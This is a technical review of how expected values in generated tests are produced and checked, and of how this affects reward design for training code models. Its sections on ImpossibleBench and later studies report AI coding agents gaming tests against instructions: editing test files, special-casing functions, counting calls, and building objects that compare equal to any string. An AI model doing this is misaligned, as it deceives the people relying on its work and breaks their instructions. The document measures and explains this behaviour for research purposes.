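If a test's input is invalid, no requirement supports its expected value. For example, if order totals can't be negative, the shop's policy doesn't cover an order of -10. A solution might still return 5, and a pipeline that recorded 5 as the expected value would fail any program that reports an error instead.

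The 4,000 problems probably waste training data more often than they reverse the reward, because wrong programs will usually fail their tests too.

Other original tests were instead too weak. In 81 of the 257 sampled problems, more than 5% of the known-wrong solutions passed them.

### Checking a model's answers against a reference

In Test Cases Scaling, the method in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, the model writes both the input and the expected value of each test. Each training problem comes with a reference solution, which the system runs on the model's input. In the first stage of training, the test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution returns the predicted value and 0 otherwise. The system never replaces a wrong prediction, so the model has to learn to make better ones.

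In the second stage, a test must also fail on a wrong program that the model wrote recently. If that is the `>` program, an assertion that shipping for an order of 49 costs 5 would earn 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second, because the `>` program gets that order right. An assertion that an order of 50 ships free would earn 1 in both stages. An assertion with the copied fee of 5 for an order of 50 would earn 0 in both.

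The second stage starts when about 75% of the tests in a training batch are right, so roughly a quarter of the model's expected values are still wrong. Those mistakes can't distort the reward for writing programs, because the system scores programs only on the dataset's own tests. The researchers had also screened the dataset, keeping only the 6,318 of 25,433 problems that had adequate tests and at least one Python solution that passed them all.

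The model's own tests do matter after training, when it writes 16 programs for a problem and picks the one that passes the most tests. On one benchmark, picking programs this way raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from only 5.6% to 5.8% without this training, and from 12.3% to 20.5% with it. Larger models write better tests without special training, but the untrained model's result shows that unchecked expected values can be of little use for choosing between programs.

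*ATGen* (2025) also checks expected values. Its success metric counts a test as a successful attack on a buggy program only if the test's expected output matches that of a trusted solution.

### No reference code or no reference at all

A training method can rely on trusted code more than its description suggests. *PyTester* (2024) presents a model that learns to write tests from a function's description "without ground truth test cases", but Liang and colleagues point out that the model's training reward involves running a reference program. After training, the model no longer needs the reference and takes only the description and the function's signature as input.

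CURE has the reverse arrangement, with trusted tests but no reference program. Both systems used trusted material to help determine the reward. A reader who knew only that PyTester has no trusted tests, or that CURE has no reference code, might wrongly conclude that the model had worked out correct behaviour by itself. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a system can access during training, during test generation and during the final evaluation.

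UTRL trains a test writer and a program writer against each other. According to *RM -RF* (2026), the test writer learns to catch the program writer's bugs, while the program writer learns to satisfy the tests. A wrong expected value could therefore affect the reward for programs. Test Cases Scaling prevents this. Liang and colleagues list a reference program among UTRL's training materials, so UTRL has a way to detect such values.

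### Agreement without a reference

ERPO, the test-time method of Xu and colleagues, has no reference code or trusted tests during training, so it uses the most common output among the model's own programs as the expected value for each input. It excludes programs that crash on an input from the count for that input. If two outputs tie for most common, both count as correct, so an even split over an order of 50 would give equal credit for charging 0 and charging 5.

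This is a published case of the harmful kind of recording, because the majority output can come from a shared bug. ERPO limits the damage by penalising low agreement without rewarding high agreement, but a correct program can still be penalised if most of the others share a mistake.

Xu and colleagues also trained on the few example tests that come with each problem, whose expected outputs are trustworthy. With an ordinary training algorithm, training on these tests raised Qwen3-4B's success rate to 33.8%, compared with 27.8% when agreement was the reward. The two rewards also used different inputs, so wrong expected values don't explain the whole gap.

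ERPO's 36.7% was higher than either. Its advantage was larger on three benchmarks the model hadn't trained on, where ERPO raised the average from 13.8% to 25.4% and ordinary training on agreement lowered it to 13.3%. So an unreliable source of expected values can still be useful if the training method accounts for its errors.

### Tests built around existing repositories

Most code in a repository has no contest result to show that it is correct. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems such as SWE-Gym and DeepSWE that train models to resolve reported issues and base the reward on tests. When a repository has too few tests for this, a pipeline can generate more, but it then needs expected values for code that may contain bugs.

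*RepoST* (2025) builds training environments from functions in repositories. A language model moves a function and the code it depends on into a separate script, then writes tests there. To check the script, the pipeline copies in the existing function as if it were a new solution. If the script produces an error, the model debugs it. Later, a model judges whether the test is correct and reasonable.

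If `shipping_fee` were the function, a correct test for an order of 50 would fail at this point. The model might then repair the test by changing the expected fee from 0 to 5. The later review could catch this only if the reviewing model relied on the policy instead of the function, even though the prompts call the function the "ground truth". If the 5 remained after review, the environment would reject any program that followed the policy.

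*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses existing code for a different task. It builds 1,648 environments from repositories in C, C++, Go and Rust. In each one, an agent gets a working program and its usage documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

An agent also writes the tests for these environments, and the pipeline flags four kinds of problem:

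- a test fails on the existing program;
- its result changes from one run to the next;
- it passes on a dummy program;
- its assertions are too weak.

The agent repairs the flagged tests over several rounds, and the pipeline keeps only those that pass all four checks. Any expected value that contradicts the existing program must therefore be changed or removed. This is close to assertion overwriting, except that the agent can also change the input or setup.

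Here the existing program is a legitimate oracle, because the task is to reproduce its behaviour. If it charges 5 for an order of 50, a reproduction should charge 5 too. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on records of agents working in these environments, which raised its score on a benchmark of the same task from 34.87% to 42.84%. This shows that the model became better at copying a program's behaviour, but not whether it became better at following a written requirement that the program violates.

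The same recorded fee would be wrong in an environment that asked the model to implement the shop's policy. Whether recorded behaviour is the right answer depends on the task, so knowing that a pipeline records existing code is not enough to judge its tests.

| Pipeline | Whose output decides | What happens when a model's test disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Chambon and colleagues' dataset | Accepted human solutions | The model writes no expected values |
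| Test Cases Scaling | A reference solution | The test earns no reward |
| ATGen | A trusted solution | The test counts as incorrect |
| ERPO | The majority of the model's programs | The model writes no expected values |
| RepoST | The function in the repository | A model debugs the script |
| ProgramGym | The program in the repository | An agent repairs the test or the pipeline drops it |

### Models that can change the tests

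A coding agent often works in a folder that contains the tests for its task, so it may be able to change them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models pass tests that no correct program can pass. It used two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench for contest problems and SWE-bench for real software issues.

Each task has two impossible versions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value contradicts the task description. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contradict each other, for example by expecting the same call to return both 4 and 5. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that each altered test failed on both the known correct fix and the unfixed code, and removed the few that didn't. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version.

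In the main experiment, agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, and an agent that obeyed them would score 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

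It matters how a model passes a test. Suppose a shop's function correctly charges nothing on an order of 50, but somebody has changed the supplied test to expect 5.

| What the model does | Fee for an order of 50 | Does the code follow the policy? | Does the supplied test stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the conflict and changes nothing | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Changes the test's expected value to 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
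| Adds a special case to the function | 5 | No | Yes |

ImpossibleBench counts both editing a test and special-casing it as cheating, though only special-casing makes the program wrong. In one scikit-learn task, the benchmark had altered an assertion to require that two references to the same Python class be different. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed `is not` to `is` and explained in a comment why the original assertion could not be true. The new assertion was sensible, but the model had disobeyed an instruction not to modify the tests.

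The method of cheating varied by model. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as counting calls so that a function could return different outputs for the same input. GPT-5 also created an object that compared as equal to any string, which satisfied two contradictory assertions.

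Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the special cases. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

The instructions also made a large difference. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt changed from a loose one to the strictest. The conflicting SWE-bench tasks already used strict instructions, but letting the model flag a faulty task and quit lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

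### Newer models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, repeated the idea with newer models and 20 small Python tasks. In each task, four tests agreed with the specification and one contradicted it. In one task, the specification was to ignore case and punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent had to follow the specification without modifying the tests, but the prompt also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

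Each model attempted every task six times, with different amounts of pressure and with or without a warning that a person would review its changes.

| Model | Attempts with cheating (of 120) | Edited the test file | Changed the solution to pass the bad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 |
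| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts involved editing the test file. In the rest, the model wrote code that violated the specification. Qwen described one of its edits as fixing a bug in the test file, which may have been accurate, since the researchers had planted a wrong test there.

The zeros for the Claude models depend on the set-up. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible versions of ImpossibleBench's own LiveCodeBench tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%.

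Much of the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment seems to come from mixed instructions. When they told the seven models that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none cheated in 280 attempts. So the models could follow the specification when the prompt made clear which source to trust. A training reward that counts only passing tests favors the tests over the specification, because a correct program that fails a wrong test gets no reward.

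### Editing supplied tests and overwriting one's own

ImpossibleBench shows that some models will edit tests or distort a program to make tests pass. It doesn't measure how often a model overwrites correct assertions in tests it wrote itself. In the benchmark's one-off tasks, the supplied test is wrong, so copying a correct program's output into it fixes it. But if a model's own test correctly expects free shipping on an order of 50 and the function charges 5, copying the output makes the test wrong.

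If a model edits supplied tests, the training system can restore the originals before computing the reward, as Zhong and colleagues did in their read-only condition. The edit then gains no reward. Tests the model wrote itself have no trusted original. The system could restore the first draft, but that might contain the wrong fee of 4 for an order of 49.

Training would directly reward overwriting expected values if a model could write, run and change its own tests and earned reward when they passed. In Pasternak and colleagues' experiment with Codex, the agent could stop only once its whole suite passed. If used as a training reward, that rule would have rewarded the agent for changing a correct expected exception to match the program.

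None of the training pipelines described here is known to have rewarded a model for overwriting its own assertions. The closest cases are the models that repair tests for RepoST and ProgramGym, but they do this while preparing environments for other agents. A value overwritten during that repair could mislead the model being trained, even if that model never changed a test.

Masud and colleagues review more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software tasks and don't describe any of the systems as rewarding a model for overwriting expected values with observed output. Their survey stops at December 2025 and leaves out papers that use a generic success signal without analysing the reward. They class test results as a reward that doesn't depend on a model. Running a test doesn't require a model, but if a model wrote or rewrote the expected value, the reward depends on that model's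 judgement or on the program whose output it copied.

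## What can a pipeline do with a failing test instead?

A tool that overwrites or deletes every failing test treats correct and incorrect tests alike. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from outside the failing run, such as an earlier version of the code, a written requirement, a second program, or a person who knows what the code is for. Each of these takes extra work, and any of them can be wrong.

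### Repairing only what stops a test from running

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, present ORION, a tool that looks for regressions in pull requests to Python projects. ORION repairs indentation, misspelt names, missing imports and other errors that keep a test from running, but it never changes what the test checks. It runs the same test on the code before and after a change, and a test edited to suit one version could hide a difference between the two. In simplified form:

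```
infer from the pull request what should change and what should stay the same
write tests for both kinds of behaviour
repair syntax, names and imports, and nothing else
run each test on the old code and on the new code
if the two results are identical:
    treat the change as harmless
otherwise:
    ask a model whether the difference breaks something that should have stayed the same
```

In one case, a developer of the video downloader yt-dlp added a check to skip broken Vimeo links in Patreon posts, but the check rejected every link. ORION had inferred from the pull request that posts with working videos should still download as before. Its test of this passed on the old code and failed on the new code.

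Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, it flagged 83 pull requests, 49 of them correctly, so 59% of its warnings were right and it caught 64% of the regressions. In 38 of those 49 cases, the evidence at least partly matched the regression that developers had reported. Claude Code read the same pull requests and gave a verdict on each. Its warnings were right more often (71%), but it caught only 42% of the regressions.

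ORION also examined 1,459 recently merged pull requests in four well-known projects and gave 28 warnings. Later changes had already removed the behaviour behind nine of these. Nine of the other 19 looked like real bugs, and the projects' maintainers have confirmed eight of them. At about 15 minutes per pull request, the runs add up to roughly 350 hours, although they can happen in parallel and cost at most $0.23 each in model fees.

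ORION flagged 44% of the harmless changes in the first experiment but less than 2% of all changes in the second, so it is hard to predict how many false alarms another project would get.

ORION's main weakness is that it relies on the old version being right. Suppose somebody changes `>=` to `>` in `shipping_fee`. The test that expects free shipping on an order of 50 passes on the old code and fails on the new code, so ORION can flag the change. If the old code already had the bug, the test fails on both versions and ORION treats the result as harmless. For a new function, there is no old version to compare against.

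A generator could adopt the repair rule without the rest of ORION. It would then keep correct assertions, but also all the wrong ones, and would need another way to tell them apart. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* similarly concludes that repair in general helps tests run, but that its effect on whether their oracles are right varies from study to study.

### Checking the value against a description

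A written description of the code can settle whether the test or the code is wrong, even when no older version exists. *Hallucination to Consensus* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in CANDOR, a Java test generator that uses several model agents. CANDOR first writes tests from the source code alone, so their expected values may copy the code's bugs. One agent then extracts requirements from the method's description. Three reasoning models separately check each expected value against those requirements, without access to the source code, and a final agent reads their arguments and decides on the value.

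In one example, a method should square some numbers in a list and cube others, depending on their positions, then add up the list. Because of a bug, it never cubes anything. The first version of the test expected 27, the faulty method's output, for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The agents changed this to the correct value, 147. This is the reverse of assertion overwriting, because a test that passed by matching the faulty output now fails and reveals the bug.

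CANDOR got between 89% and 93% of expected values right on correct programs from three sets of exercises, and 91% on one of these sets after the researchers planted faults in the programs. A single checker got only 82% to 86% right on the correct programs, so the extra checkers help. The three checkers clearly disagreed in more than 70% of cases.

They also make the process slow. A single test file could take hours before the researchers capped the length of the checkers' reasoning. The exercises were short, clearly described methods that depend on no other classes in the project, whereas much commercial code lacks clear descriptions and does depend on other classes.

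Results averaged over all assertions can also be much better than results on the inputs that trigger faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faults in programs written by language models, each triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. Ordinary generated tests triggered roughly a third of these faults but detected only 1% to 2%, because their assertions accepted the wrong output. They then kept the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the code and asked a model to write new assertions from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. A perfect oracle would have added about 30 points on average, so most of the triggered faults still went undetected.

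*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) tested five models on ten real bugs from a Java library. The models got a requirement in everyday language and the method's signature, but no source code or examples. The researchers judged the models' oracles against their own reading of the requirement. The weakest model, Mistral-7B, was right 66% of the time, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V3, was right 89% of the time. All five were perfect on a rule about time zones, but none did well on a rule that chooses a number type by counting digits.

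Four of the five models agreed with the requirement more often than with the program, which is what an oracle needs to do when the program is wrong. But Ma and Eisty wrote each requirement after reading the bug fix, so it covered the behaviour the bug had broken. A requirement written before the bug existed might not cover that behaviour. The study is also a pilot with only ten bugs.

Even an accurate check can leave a developer with mostly false alarms if few of the failing tests were right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of failing tests that are right, and suppose the check judges any failing test correctly with probability *a*. Among the tests it approves, the share that are right is then

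*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)).

If 14% of failing tests are correct, as among the failing SciPy tests, a check with *a* at 90% raises that share to 59%. If only 1.6% are correct, the estimate for a project with a bug in one unit out of ten, the check raises the share to just 13%. A developer would still dismiss about seven reports for each real bug, and the check would also throw out a tenth of the correct tests.

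### Comparing separate programs

If nobody has written down the right answer, a second program can supply one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, do this with TrickCatcher, a tool for programs that pass all their existing tests but still contain a bug. It works in these steps:

```
give a model the program and its specification, and ask for other versions
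discard the versions that fail the existing tests
ask a model for a program that generates inputs
run the original and the remaining versions on those inputs
look for a bug wherever their outputs differ
```

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that when a program failed a test ChatGPT had written directly, the test was right only 6.3% of the time. When the program was compared with two other versions, 70% to 85% of the reported failures were right. The published evaluation used 366 human-written and 151 AI-generated programs, all with hidden bugs, and TrickCatcher's precision was 2.65 times that of the best competing method. Precision would probably be lower on code that mostly works, because a faulty version can also disagree with a correct program.

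TrickCatcher's main weakness is that the program versions it generates may share the original's mistake. A model with the same training data writes each version and may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way every time. The model is also given the program under test, so it can copy the bug directly.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each version has the bug with probability *q*, and ρ measures how strongly the mistakes go together, from 0 for independent to 1 for always shared. The probability that two versions both have it is

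*q*² + ρ × *q* × (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 30%, both versions have the bug 9% of the time when their mistakes are independent, 19.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 30% when they always share it, in which case the second version adds nothing. In the shop, three programs with the same `>` would all charge 5 on an order of 50, so comparing them would show no difference.

The risk of shared mistakes is also why TrickCatcher doesn't settle disagreements by majority vote. If the original and one of the two versions charge 5 for shipping and the other correctly charges nothing, the wrong fee would win two to one.

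*HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a paper on tests for programming contests, reports a less favourable result for TrickCatcher. It adapted TrickCatcher to judge 209 programs written by models and compared the verdicts with those of the contest site Codeforces. TrickCatcher had lower precision and recall than the paper's own method, but the adaptation had changed its task from finding a bug in one program to grading many.

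Programs built separately are less likely to share a mistake. *DiffSpec* (2024) compares several implementations of eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside an operating system. It produced 1,901 tests on which the implementations disagreed. The researchers examined a random sample of 200 by hand and found four different bugs, all since confirmed. Many disagreements aren't bugs, because implementations can legitimately offer different extra functions, so somebody still has to sort them. Few projects have a second implementation to compare against.

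### Looking for wrong values after they have been recorded

A suite of overwritten tests has no failures left to investigate, but a model can still judge whether the recorded values look right. Ruberto and colleagues tested this idea, which they call LLMProphet, in the flight-booking experiment. LLMProphet would check every test in a suite this way, giving the model the other tests as examples and warning it that some of them may be wrong. A suite of 500 tests would need at least 500 queries.

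The one false alarm in that experiment came when all five examples in the prompt were wrong. With ten wrong examples, GPT-4o answered correctly again. Ruberto and colleagues suggest it was relying on what it already knew about booking flights.

That knowledge wouldn't help much in the shop's case, because a model can't work out from general facts about shipping whether an order of exactly 50 should ship free, and the tests for 49 and 60 fit either rule. Ruberto and colleagues haven't yet built a tool, and they expect the method to work less well when the behaviour is unusual or the names in the code reveal little.

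LLMProphet makes the most sense for tests that never had a predicted value, such as those from generators like EvoSuite. If a language model wrote the test, keeping the original expected value would take less compute than generating a new prediction, and the original might have come from a better source, such as the shop's policy.

### Asking the person who changed the code

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a paper from researchers at Meta, proposes separating two kinds of test. Hardening tests pass when a tool writes them and guard against later regressions. Catching tests fail on a proposed change and are meant to expose a bug in it before it goes live. A catching test can't be added to the suite along with the change it fails on. Either the programmer fixes the change or somebody discards the test, so nobody has a reason to rewrite the test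 to make it pass.

The most productive method in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that infers the purpose of a code change and lists ways the change could go wrong. The model plants each mistake in the old code and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail once the mistake is added. The system then runs these tests on the actual change. Of 811 tests written this way, 52 (6.4%) failed on the change, and each may have caught a bug.

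Most possible catches are false alarms, so Meta filters them. Fixed rules detect typical signs of a bad test, such as a broken mock or a check that items come in a particular order. Several language models also estimate how likely the new behaviour is to be a mistake. Together these automatic checks cut human review by about 70%.

If a failure still looks suspicious, a reviewer sends the engineer a short question without any test code. For the shop, it might read: "An order of 50 used to ship free and now costs 5. Is that expected?" An engineer who has just made the change can answer this quickly. Becker and colleagues note that a question about the order of items in a large data structure would take far longer, so they consider how easy a false alarm is to dismiss before deciding whether to ask.

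They contacted 41 engineers and found eight real bugs (19.5%), four of which would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours in total, or about 20 minutes for each real bug. This doesn't include the time Meta's own reviewers spent checking 600 possible catches by hand while developing the filters, or the cost of generating thousands of tests. Like ORION, the system compares a change with the version before it, so it won't find a bug that both versions share.

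Pressato, Elmoazen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments*, argue that tools that filter out failing tests throw away signs of bugs. They used CoverUp with GPT-5-mini to write 168 tests for untested code in Python projects and judged by hand whether each one pointed to a bug. They considered 56 (33.3%) valid bugs, 40 (23.8%) invalid, and the other 72 (42.9%) plausible but in need of more investigation.

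The 33.3% was held to a lower standard than Meta's 19.5%. At Meta, the engineer responsible for the code confirmed each bug, whereas Pressato and colleagues relied on their own judgement. They also assessed all the tests, not just the failing ones, so 33.3% isn't the share of failing tests that are right. The large middle group is probably the most realistic part of the result, because it shows how often even a careful reader can't decide.

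IssueSpecter, a tool by Pressato and colleagues, skips the test and prompts the model for a bug report. The model reported a defect in 94.9% of its 10,467 answers, which the researchers attribute partly to its tendency to report bugs when prompted for them. The tool therefore ranks the reports and keeps ten for each project. Of the 130 reports it kept, 49 (37.7%) described valid bugs and 20 were invalid. One report concerned the web framework Tornado, which silently dropped part of some compressed data. Another user confirmed the problem and proposed the fix suggested in the report.

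In a comparison on the same code, CoverUp's tests pointed to 56 valid bugs and IssueSpecter's reports to 70, but only six bugs appeared in both. Reports are therefore a poor substitute for reading the tests, and a team trying to find as many bugs as possible would need both.

### Overwriting the value but keeping a record

A tool could also overwrite the expected value and save the old one. In the shop, the rewritten test might look like this:

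```python
@regression_only(original_expected=0, source="shipping policy")
def test_order_of_50():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 5
```

No test generator discussed so far is known to do this, so it is only a proposal, but parts of it exist. MuTAP has both the expected and observed values in memory when it overwrites the expected one. Otterson's experiment logs every test it removes. Meta already classifies tests by purpose, as hardening or catching.

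The record can't show whether the 0 or the 5 is right. Its main use comes later, when the test fails again and a programmer has to decide whether the cause is a regression or a fix. The tool can compare the program's new output with the value it saved:

| Order | Saved value | Recorded value | New output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Somebody fixed a bug that the test had enforced |
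| 49 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Somebody introduced a regression |

In the first case, the new output matches the value the model originally derived from the policy, which would be unlikely if the change were a mistake. Without the record, the programmer sees only that a fee of 5 has become 0 and might put the bug back. The comparison can mislead if a regression produces the model's old wrong answer, such as a fee of 4 on an order of 49.

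The label also lets a training pipeline leave rewritten tests out of its reward. Suppose the suite has tests for orders of 49, 50 and 60, and the tool has rewritten the first two. Only the test for 60 then counts. The correct program and the `>` program both pass it, so the reward no longer favours the bug but can't penalise it either. A program that always charges 5 fails. A pipeline that excludes many tests may have too few left to rank programs, and would need new ones with expected values from a better source.

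A record is also easy to ignore because test runners show every passing test in green, whatever its label. A team would have to count regression-only tests separately when it reports its pass rate or mutation score.

### When reviewing failures costs more than it saves

Defenders of overwriting can reply that nearly all failing tests are wrong, so investigating them takes more time than finding the bugs justifies. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Meta. While generating tests meant to pass, one of its tools produced 13,001 that failed on the change under review. Only 29 of them (0.2%) passed on the previous version, so at most 29 could show that the change had broken something. Some of the others may have exposed older bugs, but Meta had no easy way to identify them and stopped collecting such tests.

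Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one failure, *V* the value of finding a bug now instead of later, and *p* again the share of failures that reveal a bug. Reviewing is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *V* > *c*.

The value 1/*p* is the number of failures somebody has to review for each bug, and it varies enormously:

| Failures under review | Share that reveal a bug | Reviews per bug |
|---|---|---|
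| Unfiltered tests, estimated from SciPy with a bug in one unit out of ten | 1.6% | 63 |
| Tests that ChatGPT wrote directly for programs with hidden bugs | 6.3% | 16 |
| Meta's questions to engineers | 19.5% | 5 |
| ORION's warnings on recent pull requests | 29% | 3.5 |
| Failures confirmed by two other versions, in early work on TrickCatcher | 70–85% | 1.2–1.4 |

The rows come from different code and different standards of proof, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show how much filtering matters. If each review takes five minutes, finding a bug takes more than five hours in the first row and less than half an hour in the third. A review can take much longer when a developer has to debug an unfamiliar test.

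The defenders are therefore right when a mature library has few remaining bugs, the model makes many mistakes and there is no description to check against. They are also right when a bug would do little harm, as in a single-use script. Their argument is much weaker for new code, where *p* is higher because more of the code is wrong, and for payment or security code, where *V* is higher. Developers using ReAssert could safely approve each change because they had just altered the program and knew what it should return.

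If reviewing every failure would take too long, a pipeline can reasonably leave some unreviewed, but it should still keep each original expected value, since saving one number takes almost no effort.

A team can estimate how many of its failing tests reveal bugs by reviewing a random sample before deciding what to do with the rest. If none of 50 sampled failures reveals a bug, the team can be 95% confident that the true share is below 6%. At five minutes per failure, the review would take about four hours. The team could then reasonably overwrite the assertions in the remaining tests, or it might have found a bug it wants to fix.
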